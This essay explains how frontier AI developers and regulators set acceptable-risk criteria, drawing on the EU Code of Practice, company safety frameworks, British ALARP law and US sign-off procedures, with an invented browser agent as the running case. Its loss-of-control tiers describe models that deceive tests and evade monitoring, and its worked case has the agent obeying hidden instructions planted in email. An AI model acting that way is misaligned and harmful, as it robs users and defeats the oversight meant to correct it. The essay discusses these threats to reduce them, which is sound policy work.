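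A new AI model often joins the models already available, so its risk can add to theirs, whereas a transport operator that installs a safer signalling system usually removes the old one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 1% a year before advanced AI, and each new model adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk from existing models. Suppose also that every developer allows an increase of up to 0.25 points over the models already on the market.

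| Release (invented figures) | Added to existing models' risk | Added to pre-AI risk | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 1.2% |
| 2nd | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 1.4% |
| 5th | 0.2 points | 1.0 point | 2.0% |
| 10th | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | 3.0% |

All ten releases meet the criterion, but together they triple the yearly risk. Five developers that each release three models a year would reach ten releases in eight months. A rule that limited the risk to one percentage point above the pre-AI level would have stopped the sixth release.

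*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing.

Comparing a model with those already available makes sense when anyone can download one that gives an attacker the same help, because withholding the new model then protects nobody. That reasoning doesn't apply to the example, where each release adds 0.2 points. A developer could report the increase over both baselines, so that whoever approves its marginal-risk argument sees the total increase as well as the latest step. Some companies have instead adopted clauses that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

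### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out rules for how developers set their criteria. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers large-scale "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, lists four risks that these companies must always manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

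A developer that signs the Code must define risk tiers for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they may also include other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For other risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

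When the developer applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people might get around. Suppose a tier begins where a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and outsiders using better methods have previously raised models' scores by up to 15 percentage points after release. A developer that treats 45% as the threshold has a margin equal to the largest past underestimate.

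The developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it must also send a written report to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing such models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins and explain how the developer made its decision. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so that the AI Office can check for them after release.

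CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies that define their tiers in advance cannot adjust their tolerance just before a deployment decision. The Code's timetable weakens this protection. A company can wait until two weeks before it puts the model on the market to confirm its framework, and by then it may already have many of its test results. It can also change the framework later, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, so the regulator would be able to see a late change.

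CSET notes that the Code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. AI developers must choose a standard and defend it, rather than meet a number set by a regulator, as aircraft makers do under the FAA. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure and accept very different risks. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently.

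### How OpenAI's tiers compare with the Code

OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework the Code requires. It has three tiers for each of three risks.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Matches public resources, or gives material help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks that keep small organizations from expanding their attacks | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
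| CBRN weapons | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

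These tiers describe capabilities, as the Code requires, but it is less clear whether they are measurable. People could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but the public document doesn't give them. It also describes the final determination as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence. The AI Office has a right to the unredacted framework, so it may know more than the public.

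OpenAI's public framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address it better than tests beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, whose effects depend on how people use a model at scale. However, the Code allows a developer to replace tiers with another criterion only for risks outside the required four, and manipulation is one of the four, so the framework does not meet the Code's requirements as written. OpenAI also describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

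OpenAI applies a safety margin. It treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it, and it treats the abilities found in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. It doesn't say how large the margin is. The Code also requires a framework to outline the safeguards each tier would need. OpenAI says in its document that safeguards depend on a model's capability, and it lists some general techniques, but it doesn't assign them to tiers.

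OpenAI's commitment to document its decisions comes closest to the Code. It promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

### How twelve company frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers that had promised, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, who had already criticized developers for lacking a well-defined risk tolerance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company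 "may consider" doing something. One researcher first scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%. On risk analysis, the group that includes acceptance criteria, it would score only 28%, the lowest of the four groups. A developer could improve a lot on most matters by copying its competitors, but none of them has a good answer to how much risk is acceptable.

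Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta did well on describing what it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented a process for setting it. Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its misalignment thresholds because it considered them exploratory.

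The researchers also looked for a demonstration that a company's capability thresholds and safeguards would together keep residual risk below its stated tolerance, but found none. A company could therefore follow its policy exactly and still not know whether the remaining risk was within that tolerance.

The percentages need some caution. The study covers only what companies have published, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly, and good scores could go to a company that breaks its promises. The benchmark comes from industries with decades more experience, and the researchers call it aspirational. Campos helped write both the benchmark and the study. The study discloses that SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers worked, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Other assessments use different evidence and rank companies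 differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave the two almost equal scores. The finding that no company states an acceptable probability of severe harm is more reliable than any of the scores, because anyone can check it against the twelve documents.

The scores also apply only to specific policy documents. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it published in May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing development unilaterally, and the company published its reasons for the change. OpenAI's score is for its Preparedness Framework and does not cover the tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

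Thresholds can also become harder to check from one version to the next. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of the acceleration in AI research that would cross its threshold. The next version removed the figure and the dates, and referred only to research "substantially accelerating from historical rates". For comparison, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had an unusually precise threshold for AI that improves itself, which applied if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, sustained for several months.

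## The ALARP test and how it is applied to AI

Once a firm has met a limit on risk, the limit gives it no reason to reduce the risk further. Suppose the invented firm accepts up to $15 million of expected harm a year, and its agent is expected to cause $10 million. The firm can release the agent without considering whether another $100,000 of engineering would halve the harm. British safety law goes further, requiring employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than its safety benefit is worth.

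### A death in a coal mine

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of the wall fell and killed him. The wall was hard clay with no timber or lining, and it contained a slippery fault that nobody had noticed.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who breached this duty could avoid civil liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable. In that case, the National Coal Board argued that the roadway's wall had looked strong. It also argued that having to support this roadway would mean supporting every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

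The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1949. The Board had to support only the roadways that needed it, and it had never assessed which ones those were. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can decline a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

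The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that inspectors presume an employer will adopt a safeguard unless the employer shows that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The burden of proof therefore falls on the manager who wants to decline a safeguard, not on the engineer who proposes it. In HSE's example, it is obvious that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, and that spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be.

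An employer cannot use a lack of money as a reason to omit a safety measure. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, tells its inspectors to ignore whether a company can afford a measure and to hold every company to the same standard, whatever its size. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a start-up could not release a more dangerous agent than a large competitor merely because it had less money for safeguards.

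### Three regions of risk

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. In its response, HSE noted that this use of "tolerable" was new. British regulators now sort risks into three regions: intolerable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives the boundaries for accidents at nuclear sites.

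| Yearly risk from accidents at a nuclear site | Broadly acceptable below | Intolerable above |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

People tolerate a risk in the middle region because they want the benefits of the activity and trust that someone is controlling the risk and will reduce it further when possible. Most nuclear activities fall in this region. Inspectors use the boundaries mainly to decide where to spend their time, but the legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions. A site with a risk of one in two million must still adopt a cheap safeguard that would lower it, although an inspector is unlikely to look for one.

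Above the upper boundary, ONR may order a site to shut down. It makes exceptions when there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon, but it still expects a plan for reducing it. A store full of radioactive waste, for instance, stays hazardous even if everyone stops work. A developer deciding whether to release a new AI model could rarely claim this exception, because it can choose not to release the model.

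### From good practice to a comparison of costs

An employer starts with good practice, the precautions that regulators have recognised as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. Following it is usually enough. Good practice need not be the best practice anywhere, and HSE warns its staff not to treat a strict standard as compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it.

If good practice doesn't cover the situation, the employer has to look further. HSE's withdrawn guidance on major industrial hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, put this as two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" ONR's current guidance has almost the same two questions. To answer the first, the employer lists every further measure it could take. ONR prefers measures that avoid the hazard altogether, then designs that tolerate faults, passive protection,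 protection that starts automatically, protection that a person has to start, and finally measures that only limit the damage.

The employer must then adopt each measure on the list or show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Common sense is often enough to decide this. When it is not, the employer can express both the cost and the reduction in risk in money and compare them.

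A hypothetical chemical plant shows how the sum works. The plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. A new pressure-relief system would halve that chance, preventing an average of 0.001 deaths a year, or 0.025 over the plant's remaining 25 years. The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing one death at £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the benefit about £41,000. The system would cost £150,000 after savings on repairs and insurance.

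An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead the company to reject the system, because it costs 3.6 times as much as it is worth. Under ALARP, the company can refuse only if this ratio, called the disproportion factor, is high enough to count as gross. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives inspectors a cut-off of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks that are nearly broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks at the edge of the intolerable region. If the plant's risks are near the intolerable boundary, the company must install the system, and would have to even if it cost £400,000. If they are almost broadly acceptable, it can probably refuse.

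No formula sets the cut-off between those two points, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. According to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, nuclear inspectors have started from the factors HSE submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The estimates in the calculation can also be badly wrong. HSE's inspectors assume that the estimated frequency of an accident may be off by a factor of ten or more. If explosions at the invented plant are ten times as likely as its engineers think, the relief system is worth about £410,000 and pays for itself even in an ordinary analysis. HSE therefore expects employers to test how the result changes with the assumptions, particularly when they use the calculation to justify rejecting a safeguard. It also doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only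 argument.

### Why savings do not justify removing a safeguard

Suppose the plant installs the relief system and finds that upkeep costs £20,000 a year. The system's benefit is £1,650 a year, so a manager calculates a disproportion factor of 12 and proposes to switch the system off. The company could perhaps have refused to install a system that cost so much to run, so the manager sees no reason to keep it.

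HSE would probably not accept this. Its guidance for inspectors says that relaxing controls will be exceptional, and gives two examples of when it might be justified: new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or far fewer people are now at risk. The danger has fallen in both examples, but the manager has found only a saving. HSE also does not accept a significantly lower cost as a reason to choose a less protective option, and its principles for cost-benefit analysis forbid using the analysis to undermine existing good practice.

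One reason for this asymmetry is that ALARP is a duty to reduce risk. Gross disproportion excuses an employer from reducing it further, but doesn't entitle the employer to increase it. Another reason is that a manager looking for savings could otherwise repeat the cost-benefit calculation for one safeguard after another, each time relying on an accident frequency that might be wrong by a factor of ten, and remove a plant's protection without ever having to show that what was left was safe. However, an employer that voluntarily went beyond good practice may return to the accepted standard.

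The same question arises when users complain that a browser agent asks for permission too often. By HSE's reasoning, the complaints alone would not justify dropping the requests. The firm would need evidence that the danger had shrunk, for example that the agent now almost never obeys hidden instructions. It could also replace the requests with a safeguard that protects users better, and it should consider doing so anyway if most users approve the requests without reading them.

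### A worked case: classifying X-rays of welds

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, several of whom work at HSE, applied the principle to a machine learning model in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025). Their model sorts X-ray images of welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small cavities in the metal) and lack of penetration (missing weld metal in the joint). The welds are in structures such as pipelines and pressure vessels, where a bad weld can cause a leak or a rupture.

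They tested the model on 246 images, and it classified 231 correctly. Its most dangerous errors were passing two cracked welds and seven porous ones as sound. Whether a company should use such a model depends on how the cost of those errors compares with the cost of the alternatives, so Di Francesco and colleagues priced three ways of inspecting the welds.

In manual inspection, a person examines every image for £350 and makes no mistakes. In automated inspection, the company repairs whatever faults the model reports. Hybrid inspection also uses the model, but a person checks every image it labels as cracking or lack of penetration, the two more serious faults. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. The cost of a failure is uncertain, but the assumptions imply an average of about £97,500 if a weld with lack of penetration goes unrepaired, half that for cracking and a tenth for porosity.

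| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are the expected costs per image, including repairs and failures. In the bottom row, automated inspection costs over £1,100 more than manual, even though the model correctly identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration. This is because the statistical method Di Francesco and colleagues used still leaves a chance of about 1 in 64 that the model will pass the next such weld as sound, and 1/64 of £97,500 is about £1,500.

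If the three faults are equally common, the hybrid method saves £306 on every sound weld and loses an average of £1,666 on every faulty one compared with manual inspection, so it is cheaper only when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. Fully automated inspection is never the cheapest of the three at that mix of faults. To choose between the methods, a company needs to know how often its welders produce sound welds as well as how accurate the model is.

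Di Francesco and colleagues then asked how much the company should spend on testing the model further. More testing is worth paying for only if the result could change the company's choice of method. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, they calculated that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no likely result would change the choice. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

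This stopping point is weaker than the one in *Edwards*. Under it, the company could refuse a £6,000 test because it cost slightly more than £5,107, whereas HSE tells inspectors that even a factor of 2 may not be gross disproportion. With a factor of 3, the company would have to pay up to about £15,300 for a test that settled the question completely. Di Francesco and colleagues have found the point at which testing stops being a good investment, but a British employer has to keep testing beyond it.

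Di Francesco and colleagues assume a perfect inspector, which they call unrealistic, to test the model against the strongest possible alternative. Real inspectors get tired and miss cracks. Including their errors would raise the cost of manual inspection and probably make the hybrid the better option at a smaller share of sound welds.

The assumed cost of failures, by contrast, favours the hybrid. A major failure is assumed to cost £240,000 on average, far less than the £1.65 million that HSE put on preventing a single death, so the figure includes little allowance for deaths. If failures cost ten times as much, the hybrid would be the better option only when about 98% of the welds were sound.

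In the hybrid method, the inspector never sees a cracked weld that the model has passed as sound. A browser agent that asks for approval can have the same weakness. If the agent decides which actions are risky enough to need approval, the user is never asked about dangerous actions that it has judged to be safe. Ordinary program code that requires approval before every email doesn't have this problem.

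### Applying the test to a browser agent

HSE enforces ALARP for risks to people's health and safety. The law doesn't require firms to apply it to stolen money, but the hypothetical firm can still use the same reasoning. At launch, its agent has a million users and an expected harm of $10 million a year, even though it already asks users before forwarding anything.

The firm asks what more it could do. Removing the agent's access to email would avoid the hazard but also remove the feature customers pay for. An engineer suggests a narrower rule, enforced by ordinary program code: once the agent has opened a message from an unknown sender, it can't send or forward anything until the user starts a new task. The engineer estimates that this would prevent 80% of the harm, since most malicious emails come from strangers. The remaining 20% comes from attackers who have taken over the accounts of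 people the user knows.

The rule would cost $20 million a year in engineering, computing and customer support, not counting any sales the firm might lose because the agent was less convenient. It would save $2 million on handling fraud complaints, leaving a net cost of $18 million. The firm guesses that users receive two malicious emails a year, which would make the benefit $8 million.

| Malicious emails per user per year (invented figures) | Benefit of the rule | Net cost | Disproportion factor |
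|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $18 million | 4.5 |
| 2 | $8 million | $18 million | 2.25 |
| 4 | $16 million | $18 million | 1.1 |

The British regions are based on deaths, so the firm has no official cut-off to compare these with. It has to choose a factor and defend it, preferably before doing the calculation. If it chose 3, it would have to adopt the rule unless users received fewer than 1.5 malicious emails a year. A manager who wanted to reject the rule would have to argue that attacks were about to become rarer, although the firm expects more of them.

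The manager might propose a cheaper version that applies only to messages containing links. At a net cost of $4 million, it prevents $5 million of harm, so it looks like a much better deal. HSE's inspectors, however, compare every option with the same starting point and require the employer to implement whatever is reasonably practicable. The full rule costs 2.25 times the harm it prevents, which is below the firm's cut-off, so the firm must adopt it. An economist would fairly object that this is inefficient, because the last $14 million buys only $3 million of extra safety, but a firm that followed HSE would sometimes have to spend money this way.

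### When there is little good practice to follow

ALARP works smoothly in industries where regulators and engineers have spent decades agreeing on good practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the most advanced AI has no established standards from which developers could derive safety requirements. They consider this one of the biggest difficulties in arguing that such a system is safe.

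When a technology is new, Britain's HSE expects an employer to follow whatever good practice exists and then work out from first principles whether it should do more. Existing guidance for browser agents includes advice from the NCSC and its partner agencies to limit what an agent can reach and to start with small pilots. ONR treats guidance from other government bodies as a possible source of good practice, but gives more weight to formally approved codes.

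This answers the objection in principle, but the result depends heavily on the honesty and imagination of whoever lists the possible measures. HSE's inspectors regard a risk as ALARP if neither they nor the operator can identify a further reasonable measure. A developer judging its own product could therefore pass the test by making little effort to find one. HSE had consultants compile a database of risk-reduction measures so that its assessors could suggest ones that an operator had left out. AI developers would benefit from a similar database and from an outsider who was free to add to it.

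Developers may also mistake whatever their competitors do for good practice. ONR accepts what other sites have done only if it is still relevant, and also considers whether they did it for safety reasons. If every browser agent on the market lets users approve purchases with one click, that may be only because customers like it.

### When attackers choose how often to attack

Unlike the causes of an explosion at a chemical plant, attackers adapt to safeguards. If the invented firm blocks messages from strangers, attackers may hide their instructions in shared documents instead, and the rule will prevent less harm than the engineer estimated. They may also send ten times as many emails once they find a method that works.

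ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, excludes security from its risk framework because, it says, security threats come from an "intelligent adversary" whose planned actions do not lend themselves to numerical estimates in the way that many safety problems do. Its inspectors judge security qualitatively, based on the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and how bad the consequences could be. Prompt injection also involves an adversary, so anyone who gives a precise disproportion factor for it is claiming more precision than ONR does for security threats.

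The objection weakens the arithmetic more than the test itself. ONR describes gross disproportion as primarily a qualitative test, and a firm can answer its two questions without knowing how many attacks there will be. A firm can also work the calculation backwards, as with the 1.5 emails above. It doesn't need to predict the number of attacks if it can show that any plausible number leads to the same decision. When plausible numbers lead to different decisions, the uncertainty favours the safeguard. HSE tells inspectors that measures which seem reasonable at first sight should go ahead when the uncertainty is large or the worst case could harm many people.

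An intelligent adversary also changes which safeguards deserve priority. Attackers can learn to get past a filter, but not past a firm limit on what the agent can reach. The benefit of such a limit still depends on how many attacks there would have been, but its protection doesn't weaken as attackers learn. Giving these limits priority fits ONR's preference for avoiding a hazard over controlling it.

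### When the possible harm has no upper limit

The benefit of a safeguard is the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the severity of the harm. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any reduction in that chance would then have an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every conceivable safeguard, including never releasing the model.

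Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases this problem, because the risk owner may deploy a system after deciding that further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. This is how British industry handles hazards it cannot remove, but if the benefit of further reductions really is infinite, the risk owner can never truthfully decide that they are grossly disproportionate.

Putting a finite value on the catastrophe helps only a little. At £1.65 million for each of eight billion people, human extinction would cost about £13 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth about £13 billion, and one that reduced it by one in a billion about £13 million. Nobody can tell those two safeguards apart by testing a model, so the result would depend on which reduction the assessor assumed.

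British regulators use other tools for rare disasters. ONR's table has a separate upper boundary of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Above that boundary, showing that the benefits outweigh the costs is not enough to justify carrying on. A developer could likewise set a maximum probability for a catastrophe and apply ALARP only below it, though it would still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, which is difficult. HSE also invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, and the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to confidently rule out a safety measure. Under that principle, a developer can't refuse the measure on the grounds that it doesn't understand the risk.

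Pessimistic assumptions can also mislead. ONR warns that overly cautious assumptions about severe accidents may lead a site to conclude, wrongly, that nothing more is worth doing. Suppose a developer assumes that a model acting against its intentions would defeat any monitoring. Monitoring would then have no benefit, so the developer would not have to pay for it. Under a realistic estimate, in which monitoring sometimes works, the developer would have to install it.

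For catastrophic risks, ALARP is useful mainly because it makes a developer list the safeguards it has not adopted and give a reason for each. It cannot show that the remaining risk is small enough to impose on everyone else.

### The EU's wording on risk reduction

European lawmakers have argued over whether cost should count in deciding how far to reduce risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those affecting access to jobs or education, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this was unworkable because a developer can nearly always do more. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits.

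Their main evidence comes from medical devices, where European law already used the same phrase, "as far as possible". An international standard for managing device risks had treated the phrase as similar to ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later version of the standard stated that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk and start selling. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

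Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a very strict rule can encourage companies to weigh costs in secret, whereas a reasonableness test makes them do it openly. The consultants' advice supports the claim about secrecy, but it doesn't show that devices became less safe. The strict rule may still have led some manufacturers to do more for safety than they otherwise would have. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also accept that judging reasonableness involves values as well as facts, so they want regulators and the people affected to have a say. Otherwise, the company alone would decide how much to spend on other people's safety.

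Article 9 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. On its own, this wording doesn't mention cost and is closer to the "physically possible" standard that the Court of Appeal distinguished from reasonable practicability in *Edwards*. But Article 9 applies only to risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, which gives them some room to argue that a measure would be excessive. It has no equivalent of the gross disproportion test, so it doesn't specify how strong that argument must be.

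These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, the requirements will not apply to many browser agents. An agent that orders groceries is not obviously a high-risk system, though one that an employer uses to screen job applications could be.

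Britain may revise its own approach in the meantime. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation called for a "radical reset". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, highlights a recommendation related to the gross disproportion test and expects it to matter well beyond the nuclear industry. The government has accepted all the taskforce's recommendations and, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

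## Who signs for the risk

Suppose the invented firm adopts the full rule from its ALARP calculation, so its agent can no longer send anything after opening a stranger's message. Expected harm falls from $10 million a year to $2 million, well below the firm's limit of $15 million. The engineers can find no further measure that ALARP would require. But the estimates may be wrong, so someone still has to decide whether to release the agent and answer for that decision later.

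### What a sign-off records

In a sign-off, a person accepts a residual risk on an organization's behalf. A useful sign-off includes the person's name, the risk, the conditions for accepting it and an expiry date. At the invented firm, the vice-president in charge of the agent might accept an expected $2 million a year in thefts caused by hidden instructions in email. The acceptance would expire after six months, or sooner if the agent exceeds five million users, the sending rule is turned off or more than 1% of test attacks succeed.

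The firm needs one named person to sign for a release, because if twelve people approve it together, each can assume that another has checked the attack figures. That person needs to sign for a stated risk, so that the signature doesn't cover hazards nobody discussed. For example, if nobody discussed whether an agent could leak medical records, a vice-president who signed for its release has not accepted that risk.

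The conditions make the acceptance depend on the facts that justified it. At $2 per user, expected harm would reach $10 million at five million users and the firm's limit at 7.5 million users, so the cap forces a new decision before growth brings expected harm to the limit. The expiry date makes the firm reconsider even if the facts have changed in a way that nobody thought to list. It also means that the vice-president must persuade the firm to continue, whereas without a date a worried engineer would have to persuade it to stop.

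A signature has little value if the signer can't refuse to give it. If the chief executive has already announced the launch date, the vice-president's signature only establishes whom to blame.

### The federal authorization to operate

US federal agencies require a senior official to sign before a computer system goes into use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually called SP 800-37. After some preparatory work, an agency that wanted its staff to use a browser agent would go through these steps:

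1. The agency rates the harm that a failure of the system could do as low, moderate or high.
2. It chooses safeguards to match and records them in a plan.
3. It puts the safeguards in place.
4. An assessor tests whether they work and reports the failures.
5. The system's owner fixes what it can and lists the remaining weaknesses, with a date for repairing each.
6. An "authorizing official" reads the plan, the assessor's report and the list of weaknesses, and decides whether to accept the risk.
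7. The agency monitors the system and reports changes to the official.

The official's written decision includes the terms of the authorization and its end date. An agency that monitors its systems well enough can replace the end date with regular reviews and extra reviews after specified events. If the official refuses authorization, the agency does not start the system, or shuts it down if it is already running.

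NIST also makes it hard for responsibility to become unclear. The official may have a representative do the preparation but must sign personally. When the official leaves, the successor reviews the file and either accepts the same risk or calls for a new authorization. The official must be a government employee, so the contractor that built the system can't accept its risk on the agency's behalf.

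### Graver risks need a more senior signature

The US military also has a rule about the rank of the person who signs. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), sorts each hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. A catastrophic accident kills someone, permanently disables someone or costs at least $10 million. A negligible one costs less than $100,000 and causes no injury serious enough for anyone to miss a day of work.

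| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Defense Department's acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the top acquisition official of the Army or other military service. A representative of the equipment's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The soldiers who could be hurt are therefore represented in the decision, unlike the victims of a hijacked browser agent.

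The table gives odd results for the invented firm, whose $2 million of expected harm a year comes from 4,000 thefts of $500 each. The table classes the thefts as negligible in severity but frequent, so the risk is medium and the programme manager could sign for it. If the same $2 million came from a 2% yearly chance of a single $100 million disaster, the risk would be high. It makes sense for the most senior people to decide on the rare disaster, but a company that copied the table would also need a rule for small losses that add up, or nobody senior would see the 4,000 thefts.

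MIL-STD-882E assesses software by how much control it has over a hazard instead of by its probability of failure, because engineers cannot work out from past data how often a piece of software will fail. Software that can cause a catastrophe without human intervention needs the most analysis and testing. If a programme skips that work, it must record the risk as high, and the manager must either pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk. In a company without such a rule, skipping tests can make a risk look smaller, because the problems they would have found go unrecorded.

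### OpenAI's route

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.

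If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. That person can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI notes that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but a reversal after release cannot undo what users have already done with the model.

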